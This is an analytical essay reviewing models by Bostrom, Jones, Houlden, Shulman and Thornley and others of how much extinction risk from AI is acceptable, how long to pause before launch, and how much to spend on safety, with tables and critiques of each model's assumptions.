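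The best wait is also longer if each year's decision-makers count everyone alive at that time. Births keep adding young people to the group, so its death rate stays much closer to 0.76% than an ageing group's would. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is then close to 20 years.

Better medicine could have a larger effect. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Most people now alive could then expect to live another 50 years, so it might make sense to wait that long for a very safe launch. A commenter on Bostrom's post complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because his main results assume that people will keep dying at today's rates unless superintelligence arrives. Bostrom replied that anti-ageing research has been slow so far. He added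 that weaker AI might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A late pause has another advantage if safety research speeds up near the end. Until a system that could become superintelligent exists, researchers have to work with weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it under tight controls and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a safety windfall.

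He therefore splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, while developers are still building the system, launch risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. In the second, once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years with the finished system cut the risk by almost half, which would take 12 or 13 years at the earlier rate of 5% a year.

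For most starting risks and rates of progress, he finds that it is best to pause briefly before deployment, often for a few months to a little over a year. He also finds that in many cases developers should speed up the building phase if they can, so that research on the finished system can start sooner.

In Bostrom's tables, most of the recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. He assumes that progress slows at these points, so the recommended lengths mostly reflect his guesses about when that happens. He calls those guesses plausible but gives no data for them.

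The advice to hurry is less secure than the advice to pause. In his example, a system would normally be ready in ten years, and the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until then. He finds that developers should build the system at once, if they can, and then pause for 1.3 years. The table compares this with the alternatives, using his rates of safety progress but counting all years of life equally.

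| Plan | Risk at launch | Expected years, constant 2.5% death rate | Expected years, death rate rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, launch at once | 50% | 700 | 700 |
| Build now, pause 1.3 years | 26% | 1,002 | 1,025 |
| Build in ten years, launch at once | 30% | 773 | 904 |
| Build in ten years, pause 1.3 years | 16% | 900 | 1,072 |

The pause is well worth having in every version. Building faster helps only with the higher death rate, and only if the pause happens. With the more realistic death rate, taking the full ten years is better even if the pause is certain. If competition forced developers to launch as soon as they could, the fast route would leave people worse off than the slow one. This is a real danger, since Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead. He also discounts the future at 3% a year and assumes that life after launch will be twice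 as good. Together these assumptions favour speed in this example, so his advice to hurry depends on them as well as on the death rate.

### Safety tests

A fixed launch date is a poor plan if developers learn as they work how dangerous their system is. To model this, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the launch risk when the system is first ready, and that it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk at that point, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time.

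Suppose safety work has cut each of the seven possible risk levels by a fifth, so that they average 40%. If the system passes its first test, the estimated risk falls to about 24%, because safer systems pass more often. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%. The test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since the system would pass 90% of the time in one case and 80% in the other. Several failures in a row would be strong evidence of serious danger.

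Testing lets developers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. The overall benefit is below 4% in all eight scenarios, partly because he assumes weak and infrequent tests. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails one.

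### The old, the sick and the poor

How long a person should want to wait before launch depends heavily on how many years they have left. If the risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, somebody with ten years left should want to wait about four months, until the risk falls to about 48%, while somebody with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until it falls to 13%. Even this understates the difference, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that everyone would have after a safe launch, so the danger of dying gives her almost no reason to hurry yet.

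Bostrom concludes that a policy that gives priority to the worse off, as many theories of social welfare do, should aim for an earlier launch of advanced AI than one that treats everyone alike. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch. The poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and they also tend to have fewer years left, although populations in poor countries are younger.

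This depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom prefers to compare people's whole lifespans, though one could argue that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks they have equal claims to it, because their whole lifespans would be the same. In rich countries, comparing whole lifespans tends to favour older people, because today's children will probably live to a greater age.

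The "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but later years add little, gives the opposite result. Superintelligence then loses most of its appeal as a way to extend life, and an early launch mainly threatens young people, who might otherwise reach 70. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns 70. If only those years count, a safe launch can add at most four expected years, and her risk cutoff is 1 − 36/40, or 10%, compared with Bostrom's 97% when ageing ends. The cutoff would be higher if the launch also improved her quality of life, but someone who holds this view should still want to wait much longer.

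Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. A healthy 90-year-old with friends and much to look forward to would have good reason to go on living. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that even people in poor health value extra time highly, but it doesn't show that a thousand extra years would be worth anything like a thousand times as much as one.

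### Does the 97% cutoff justify killing most people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says launch risk can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, provided survivors live 1,400 years in either case. One reader objected that almost everybody would find the certain death of 97% of people horrifying, and that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants and extinction would leave nobody.

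Bostrom replied that 97% is only the level of risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He thinks killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers match. He also noted that choosing victims at random would give people equal chances but very unequal outcomes.

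The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance helps little here, because somebody would have to decide to launch. The timing model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If safety improves by 10% a year, the model's launch threshold is a 19% risk. In the version where the deaths are certain, launching at that threshold would kill over a billion people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable cares about more than average life expectancy.

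Another commenter on Bostrom's post objected that the model ignores fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including such fates would lower the cutoff. If one failure in ten gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the good outcome is good, the cutoff would drop from 97% to 88%. If every failure did, the cutoff would be 49%. But in his paper, Bostrom raises the possibility that misaligned AI might take over without killing everyone. People could then accept a higher chance of misalignment than the cutoff suggests.

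### What living people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what living people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. Kulveit also said that in the surgery comparison the patient's wishes don't matter, because a planner decides when to operate.

In reply, Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but he noted that people also love their parents, who can't wait as long, and he thought the two concerns might roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better. He treated the wish for humanity to continue as a matter for the analysis of existential risk, which he had postponed. On the patient's wishes, he said one can study the trade-offs without saying who should decide.

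The most important omission is the wish for humanity to survive, but that wish has to be strong to change the result. If somebody valued humanity's survival as much as her own 1,400 extra years, and would care about it even if she died first, waiting would bring her twice the benefit from safety progress. Her launch threshold today would then fall from 19% to about 10%. If she valued it only as much as 100 extra years, the threshold would fall to about 18%. The person-affecting case for speed is therefore fairly robust for people mildly concerned about posterity, but not for those who care about it as much as their own survival.

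Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, rejected the whole approach. He compared it to asking what a person should do if they want to stay alive and don't mind killing others. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. The comparison with a killer is unfair to the person-affecting view, which gives full weight to everybody alive, but his point about earlier generations is strong. By this reasoning, anyone in any century with 40 years left and nothing to gain by waiting should accept a 97% risk of extinction for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, and if one earlier generation had taken that bet and lost, nobody alive today would exist.

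Bostrom replied that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments give future people less weight, but said this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is content. Another commenter pointed to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. The survey gives Bostrom some support, but finding extinction less than uniquely bad is very different from being indifferent to it.

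### From model to slogan

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" as a general case for acceleration, without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. His paper says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and lists many ways a pause could backfire. But Habryka noted that it also calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if living people alone count.

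Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) soon confirmed part of the prediction. The article presents the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration" and as a striking change in Bostrom's thinking. It keeps the word "cautious" but overstates the change. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, already says that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because technology might save people who would otherwise die.

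In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He says the same of a recent paper by Amodei. Häggström, who is 58, worries about himself as well as future generations, and writes about his chances of reaching 65 before AI kills him. Living people can oppose acceleration out of self-interest if they think launch risk is high. Bostrom's own model supports this, since a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year justifies waiting nine years or more. But "accelerationism" describes only half of Bostrom's advice, because he wants developers to slow down before they deploy the system.

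A supporter in the discussion went further than Bostrom and said that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another commenter objected that failing to prevent a death is different from causing it, and that nobody has a right to a cure that scientists haven't discovered. The supporter answered that someone who uses a gun to stop a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and that a government that forcibly halts AI development would do the same. This comparison would be convincing if the operation were known to be safe, but if the surgeon might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping her for a while could save more patients. The supporter granted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

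## How much extinction risk an economic planner would accept for growth and longer lives

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is about how low the extinction risk from AI has to be to be acceptable. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he called this the Oppenheimer question. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and reported that it was very small. To work out how small is small enough, Jones used the kind of model that economists use to study business cycles and asset prices.

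Jones's models describe a planner who adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, gives later dates less weight, and picks the option with the highest expected total. The planner counts people born later, and so takes a discounted version of the impersonal view. In his models for people now alive, Bostrom mostly weighs years of life against each other. Jones also counts consumption, so he needs to know how much consumption a year of life is worth.

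### Six years of consumption for a year of life

Governments already put a money value on preventing one death, called the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from what people pay for small cuts in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

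The ratio comes out well above one, meaning that a year is worth more than everything a person consumes in it, because the calculation prices all consumption at the low value of the last dollar. The first few thousand dollars pay for food and shelter, while the last few thousand pay for things people could do without.

How quickly the ratio rises as people get richer depends on the curvature of utility in consumption (γ). Jones scales each version of his model so that death counts as zero and a year of average American life today counts as 6. The table shows how much a year of life would be worth to someone richer.

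| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Double | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. If γ is above 1, more consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, and at a γ of 2 the average American is already six sevenths of the way there.

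### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, society can run an AI that raises consumption by g a year, but each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner decides how long to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

Suppose that growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, and the planner is considering one more year of use. Consumption would be 10% higher in every later year, which is worth a tenth of a year's consumption each time. But there is also a 1% chance of losing each of those years, which are worth six years of consumption apiece, so the expected loss is 0.06. The gain is larger, and the planner carries on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, until the loss catches up with the gain. If v is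 the value of a year of life in years of consumption, the planner stops when

δ × v = g, or v = g/δ

In this example g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

The next table gives the best period of use and the resulting total risk of extinction for growth of 10%. The columns for 1% and 2% are from the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and the other two follow from the same rule.

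| Curvature (γ) | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 years, 50% | 40 years, 33% | 7 years, 10% | no use |
| 2 | 11 years, 5% | 4.5 years, 4% | 11 months, 1.4% | no use |
| 3 | 6 years, 3% | 2.4 years, 2% | 6 months, 0.7% | no use |

With log utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2, the planner stops after consumption has risen by 57%. Jones says he made up the risk figures, and the answer is extremely sensitive to them under log utility.

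The curvature of the utility function affects when the planner stops but not whether the planner starts, because in every version a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. With 10% growth, the yearly risk has to be below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, for the planner to start.

The discount rate cancels out of the rule. If ρ is 1%, an endless run of equal years is worth 100 present ones, so another year of AI brings a gain of 10 years' consumption (100 × 0.1) and an expected loss of 6 (100 × 0.06). If ρ is 5%, an endless run is worth only 20 present years, and the gain and loss shrink to 2 and 1.2, but the gain is still larger by the same proportion. The number of people cancels in the same way, so the planner would run the AI for just as long if only people now alive counted. Discounting mattered in the earlier examples because waiting pushed the benefits into later years, whereas here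 they all begin immediately.

This result depends on the simplified timing. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden spreads the risk over the years of use and lets the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With γ just above 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner never uses the AI. The AI now adds only eight percentage points to annual growth, and extinction would also destroy the growth people could have had without it. The discount rate also no longer cancels out, because the later years at stake are richer than the early ones.

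Growth of 10% is a generous assumption. Jones points out that American living standards have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that neither electricity nor the internet changed the trend. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that tasks AI can't yet do, which he calls weak links, will delay the large gains. The risks may come sooner, because an AI that is superhuman only at software could still hack the financial system. If AI raised growth to 5% and carried a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ would be 5, and the planner would leave AI off whatever the curvature.

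### A single gamble for faster growth

The second model is closer to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, because all the risk comes at launch. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%.

When γ is 2, the value of the future per person now alive is

7/d − 1/(d + g)

where d is pure time preference plus the yearly death rate minus the birth rate. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were already at the ceiling of 7, and the second is the shortfall from that ceiling. Jones sets pure time preference minus the birth rate at 1%, which he calls the effective rate of time preference, and the death rate at 1%, so d is 2%. Without AI the future is worth 325, and with 10% growth it is worth 341.7. The planner accepts a launch risk P as long as (1 − P) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the cutoff is 4.9%.

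Even infinite consumption, which would remove the shortfall, would raise the total only to 350 and the cutoff only to 7.1%. The table gives the working paper's cutoffs and adds a row for γ = 1.5, calculated from the same model.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
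| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or below, the planner would take any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, because well-being would then be infinite too. Jones finds this unappealing. In his talk he said there was no way he would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for 10% growth, and he concluded that log utility doesn't describe him. The cutoffs he gave in the talk for higher γ were lower, at 2% for a γ of 2 and 0.5% for a γ of 3, but the pattern is the same.

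These results depend mostly on the ceiling, but Houlden mentions an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise it. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics, so the best life that money could buy was worse than it is today. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to about 19%. A planner who expects AI to bring new kinds of goods should therefore accept more risk than one who expects only more of the existing kinds.

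### Lives against lives

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff far more than infinite wealth does, except when γ is close to 1. Jones explains that saved lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his talk he said, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." Extra consumption adds less and less well-being as people get richer, whereas each extra year of life adds a full 6 or 7 units, the same amount that extinction takes away for each year lost.

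Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate without changing growth, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 26%, compared with 29% when growth also rises to 10%. A safe launch would lower d from 2% to 1.5%, making a stream of equal years worth a third more, so the planner could accept a risk of up to 25%. With very high curvature, consumption hardly matters and the cutoff approaches 25%. Houlden uses this to explain why the results for halved death rates all end up near that level.

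Smaller medical gains also raise the cutoff noticeably. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, cutting the death rate by a tenth raises the cutoff from 4.9% to about 10%, and cutting it by a quarter raises the cutoff to 17%. So even someone who thinks AI will only speed up ordinary medicine has reason to accept more risk than they would for growth alone.

Jones's death rate of 1% gives people another 100 years on average, much more than they actually have. If they instead had 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, doubling that would raise the cutoff to 40%. If they went on to live another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's surgery example, the cutoff would be about 72%. Much of the gap between Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% comes from different medical forecasts, and most of the rest comes from discounting. Bostrom's later model also counts each additional year of life for less, which Jones doesn't do.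 Doing so would lower these figures somewhat.

The planner's impersonal view affects the cutoff only by subtracting the birth rate from pure time preference, ρ, to give the effective discount rate. An effective rate of 1% therefore gives the same cutoff whether only people now alive count and ρ is 1%, or everyone born later also counts and ρ is 2.6%, given today's world birth rate of about 1.6% a year. When Jones lowers the effective rate, the cutoff falls if AI brings only growth and rises if it also lengthens lives.

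### Whose curvature counts

The results change most between γ = 1 and γ = 2, where many estimates lie. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say comfortably covers the reasonable ones. They prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals support them. With such values, their planner may refuse to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction can't be cut to zero. Only unbounded well-being overturns that result. Their formulas include consumption and humanity's survival but not individual lifespans, so they omit the benefit of longer lives, which raises Jones's cutoffs most.

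Growiec and Prettner also warn that these estimates come from a different kind of choice. Economists infer γ from how people spread their spending over time or handle ordinary financial risks. The formula assumes that the same γ describes people's attitudes to extinction risk, but someone who saves steadily for retirement may have no particular view about risking human extinction.

People with the same γ would also accept different risks if some were richer than others. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American, two and a half to someone who consumes half as much, and thirteen to someone who consumes twice as much. In the first model, with 10% growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% and the richer one less than 0.8%. In the second model, the poorer person would accept a one-time risk of up to about 10%, twice the cutoff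 for the average American. Jones's planner represents everyone, but the models start from American consumption. A planner for the whole world would accept more risk for growth, because most people are poorer than the average American.

In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's business school, Jones says that poorer countries may tolerate more risk for this reason. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner share this second worry and suggest that low values of γ could represent a world in which a few such people decide for everyone. Any country or company that accepts an extinction risk imposes it on everyone else, so an entrepreneur who accepts a 35% risk also exposes the American whose cutoff is 5%.

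### When waiting makes AI safer

Jones leaves safety work out of both models. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until researchers can't reduce the risk any further, and says that calculations like his would apply from that point. His cutoffs, like Bostrom's 97%, therefore don't account for the option of launching later.

The second model can show how much difference the option to wait makes. Suppose that while the planner waits, launch risk falls by 10% a year and the economy grows by 2%. The next table compares the planner's launch threshold at today's consumption with Jones's cutoff.

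| Curvature (γ) | Benefits of a safe launch | Cutoff if the choice is now or never | Launch threshold if waiting is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 10% growth | 35% | 6% |
| About 1 | 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10% growth, death rate halved | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 10% growth, death rate halved | 26.5% | 5% |

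If γ is 2 and AI would halve the death rate, a planner facing a 29% extinction risk should wait about 17 years, until the risk has fallen to 5%. The planner loses little by waiting because life before the launch is already good. An ordinary year is worth 6, and even unlimited wealth could only raise that to 7. The main loss is the deaths that AI might have prevented. A planner who looked fairly reckless therefore becomes cautious when given the option to wait, provided that safety improves in the meantime.

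Houlden had already added pauses to Jones's first model. He assumes growth of 30% a year while the AI runs and 2% otherwise, with a yearly risk of 1% before any pause. In one exercise, a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in some other cases it lowers it by about 0.4%.

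In a second exercise, the planner chooses the length of the pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% with each year of pause. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Houlden originally concluded that a pause is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly and either curvature or the discount rate is low. In August 2025 he reported a coding error: the program had selected the best of nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected results favor a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

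The correction weakens his conclusion considerably. On his assumptions, with γ at 2, a discount rate of 2% and risk falling by 10% a year, the best pause lasts about 14 years and raises the value of the future by nearly 1%. At a discount rate of 5%, the best pause lasts two or three years and brings almost no benefit. When the post is cited as evidence against a long pause, the figure may come from the uncorrected version.

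Jones would like AI development to slow down. In his talk he proposed taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research, a kind of spending he had already studied in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He thought a 10% tax would achieve little and suggested one that would multiply the chips' price several times. He regretted that this would delay cures for cancer, but wanted to get them safely. His high cutoffs are therefore poor support for accelerating AI, and in the Stanford article he cautioned that his results are neither a forecast nor a recommendation.

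### One death in ten or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

Jones's planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equal to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones names this as another weakness, and it also came up in the dispute over Bostrom's 97%. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones says their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

The equivalence is more surprising for this planner than for Bostrom, because this planner counts future generations. It holds because births are assumed to be a fixed share of the population, so if a tenth of humanity died, every later century would have a tenth fewer people. In reality, the survivors could have more children and restore the population within a few generations, as has often happened after wars and plagues, but no recovery is possible after extinction. A planner who allowed for this would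 accept less extinction risk, especially at a low discount rate. The earlier point from *The Paradox of Doom* about children as a hedge also supports lower cutoffs.

Different assumptions about population can also raise the cutoff. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous writer harsimony (2024) found it strange that AI should double lifespans without changing the birth rate. If AI raised population growth from 1% a year to 2%, whether through births, longer lives or digital minds, the planner in harsimony's version would accept an extinction risk of up to 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's. The cutoff rises because the total-utilitarian sum counts the billionth extra person as much as the first, so with fast enough population growth the planner would accept almost any risk.

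To limit this effect, harsimony assumed that each additional person adds less value than the last, much as each additional dollar does. One version lowered the cutoff to 36%, and another, in which value diminishes faster, lowered it to 8%. The 8% is close to the 7.1% that Jones finds for infinite consumption alone, which suggests that extra people hardly count in that version. But these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of unit for population. The result barely responded to population growth when harsimony counted actual people, and responded noticeably only when today's population was set to 1. A sound method would give the same advice in either unit.

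A more serious problem for all of these cutoffs is that AI developers may face the choice more than once. As harsimony points out, a rule that permits a large risk each time leads to ruin if society keeps applying it. If a planner accepted a 29% risk for each of three successive systems, humanity would have a 36% chance of survival. After five systems, the chance would be 18%. A planner who considered the later risks would find the first one less attractive, since a safe launch would only lead to the next risk.

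## Giving descendants some weight, but not astronomical weight

Most people's views fall somewhere between counting every possible future life in full and counting only people now alive. They care about their children and grandchildren, and would be sorry to learn that humanity was going to die out in 300 years. But they wouldn't accept lasting poverty for a slightly better chance that somebody will be living near another star in a million years. Even Barnett, who rests his case for speed on people now alive, writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that he doesn't totally disregard future generations. He notes that almost nobody would accept a catastrophic war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

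The Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* reaches no firm answer on whether a good life that would otherwise never have existed is worth as much as a premature death prevented. It still favors prioritizing extinction-level risks, such as those from advanced AI, because they are so large and neglected that they would matter even on much lower estimates of how many people they affect.

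### Why governments can't act on the whole future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley develop such a position for democratic governments. Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on that premise, because many citizens reject it and because acting on it would require too much sacrifice from people alive now.

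If the loss is as large as Bostrom's 2003 figures suggest, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny cut in risk. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small danger. It could build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the rest of the world and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of cures for their diseases. A democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens.

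This is mainly a political objection. A utilitarian could answer that the voters are mistaken, and the argument doesn't prove otherwise. But a pause needs laws, and a law probably won't last if most voters think it sacrifices them for hypothetical people.

### A $400 billion test

Shulman and Thornley propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, using the value of a statistical life that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American then has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of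 dying in a car accident.

They then list precautions that the US government could take, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Together these would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect them to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

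The 0.1 points is the weakest number, because Shulman and Thornley support it only with their judgment that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. But the programme would still break even at about 0.06 points, and they think 0.5 is a better estimate. At 0.5 points, with the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, and on the cautious assumptions that part would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about one in 65,000.

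Shulman and Thornley treat concern for future generations as one more thing that citizens may be willing to pay for. Some precautions, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild, do little for people now alive. If the average American would pay $5 a year for such precautions, an illustrative figure rather than a survey result, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think would buy extensive refuges. That $1.65 billion would add about 4% to the main programme's cost of $40 billion a year. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to accept the level of spending that results, even when lobbying in private. Otherwise, other citizens may fear what longtermists would do with power.

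Surveys suggest that people's concern for posterity depends heavily on what they have in mind. Shulman and Thornley report that in the survey by Schubert and colleagues that came up in the dispute over Bostrom's paper, only 23% of people at first judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. AI enthusiasts predict such a life, so people who believe them may be more reluctant to risk extinction. But the survey doesn't show how much anyone would give up to prevent it.

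### What Jones would spend on AI safety

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should invest in reducing the danger. At his usual value of $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year's income, since American GDP per person is about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the payment over that period would take roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones then reduces this figure because spending might remove only part of the risk.

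Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans limited their activity so much during the pandemic that they lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid was. Jones admits that the comparison has many limitations and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to give up. Still, the response to Covid shows that a rich society will accept a large loss to avoid a small chance of death, at least when people are already dying.

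His model divides a typical person's income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the danger either strikes or passes for good. In the main version, the risk is 1% without any safety spending. Half of that can't be removed at any price, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what is left of the other half. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

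0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s)

The best share of GDP to spend on safety is the one at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones calculates that this share is 15.8% a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between zero and 2%. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, and it averaged 8.1%.

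These figures leave out future generations. Jones also tried adding one generation as large as today's population, with each new life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This tripled what was at stake and raised the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

But the prices in Jones's paper don't support shares this high. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years uses up 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 at the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare one year's sacrifice with the value of the rest of a person's life, although the sacrifice lasts ten years.

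If all ten years count, it takes ten times as much risk to justify the same spending. At a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend in the main version is then zero. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, some spending is worthwhile in fewer than a fifth of cases, compared with two thirds in the paper. So the paper's finding that at least 1% of GDP is usually justified doesn't hold for the low risks it assumes.

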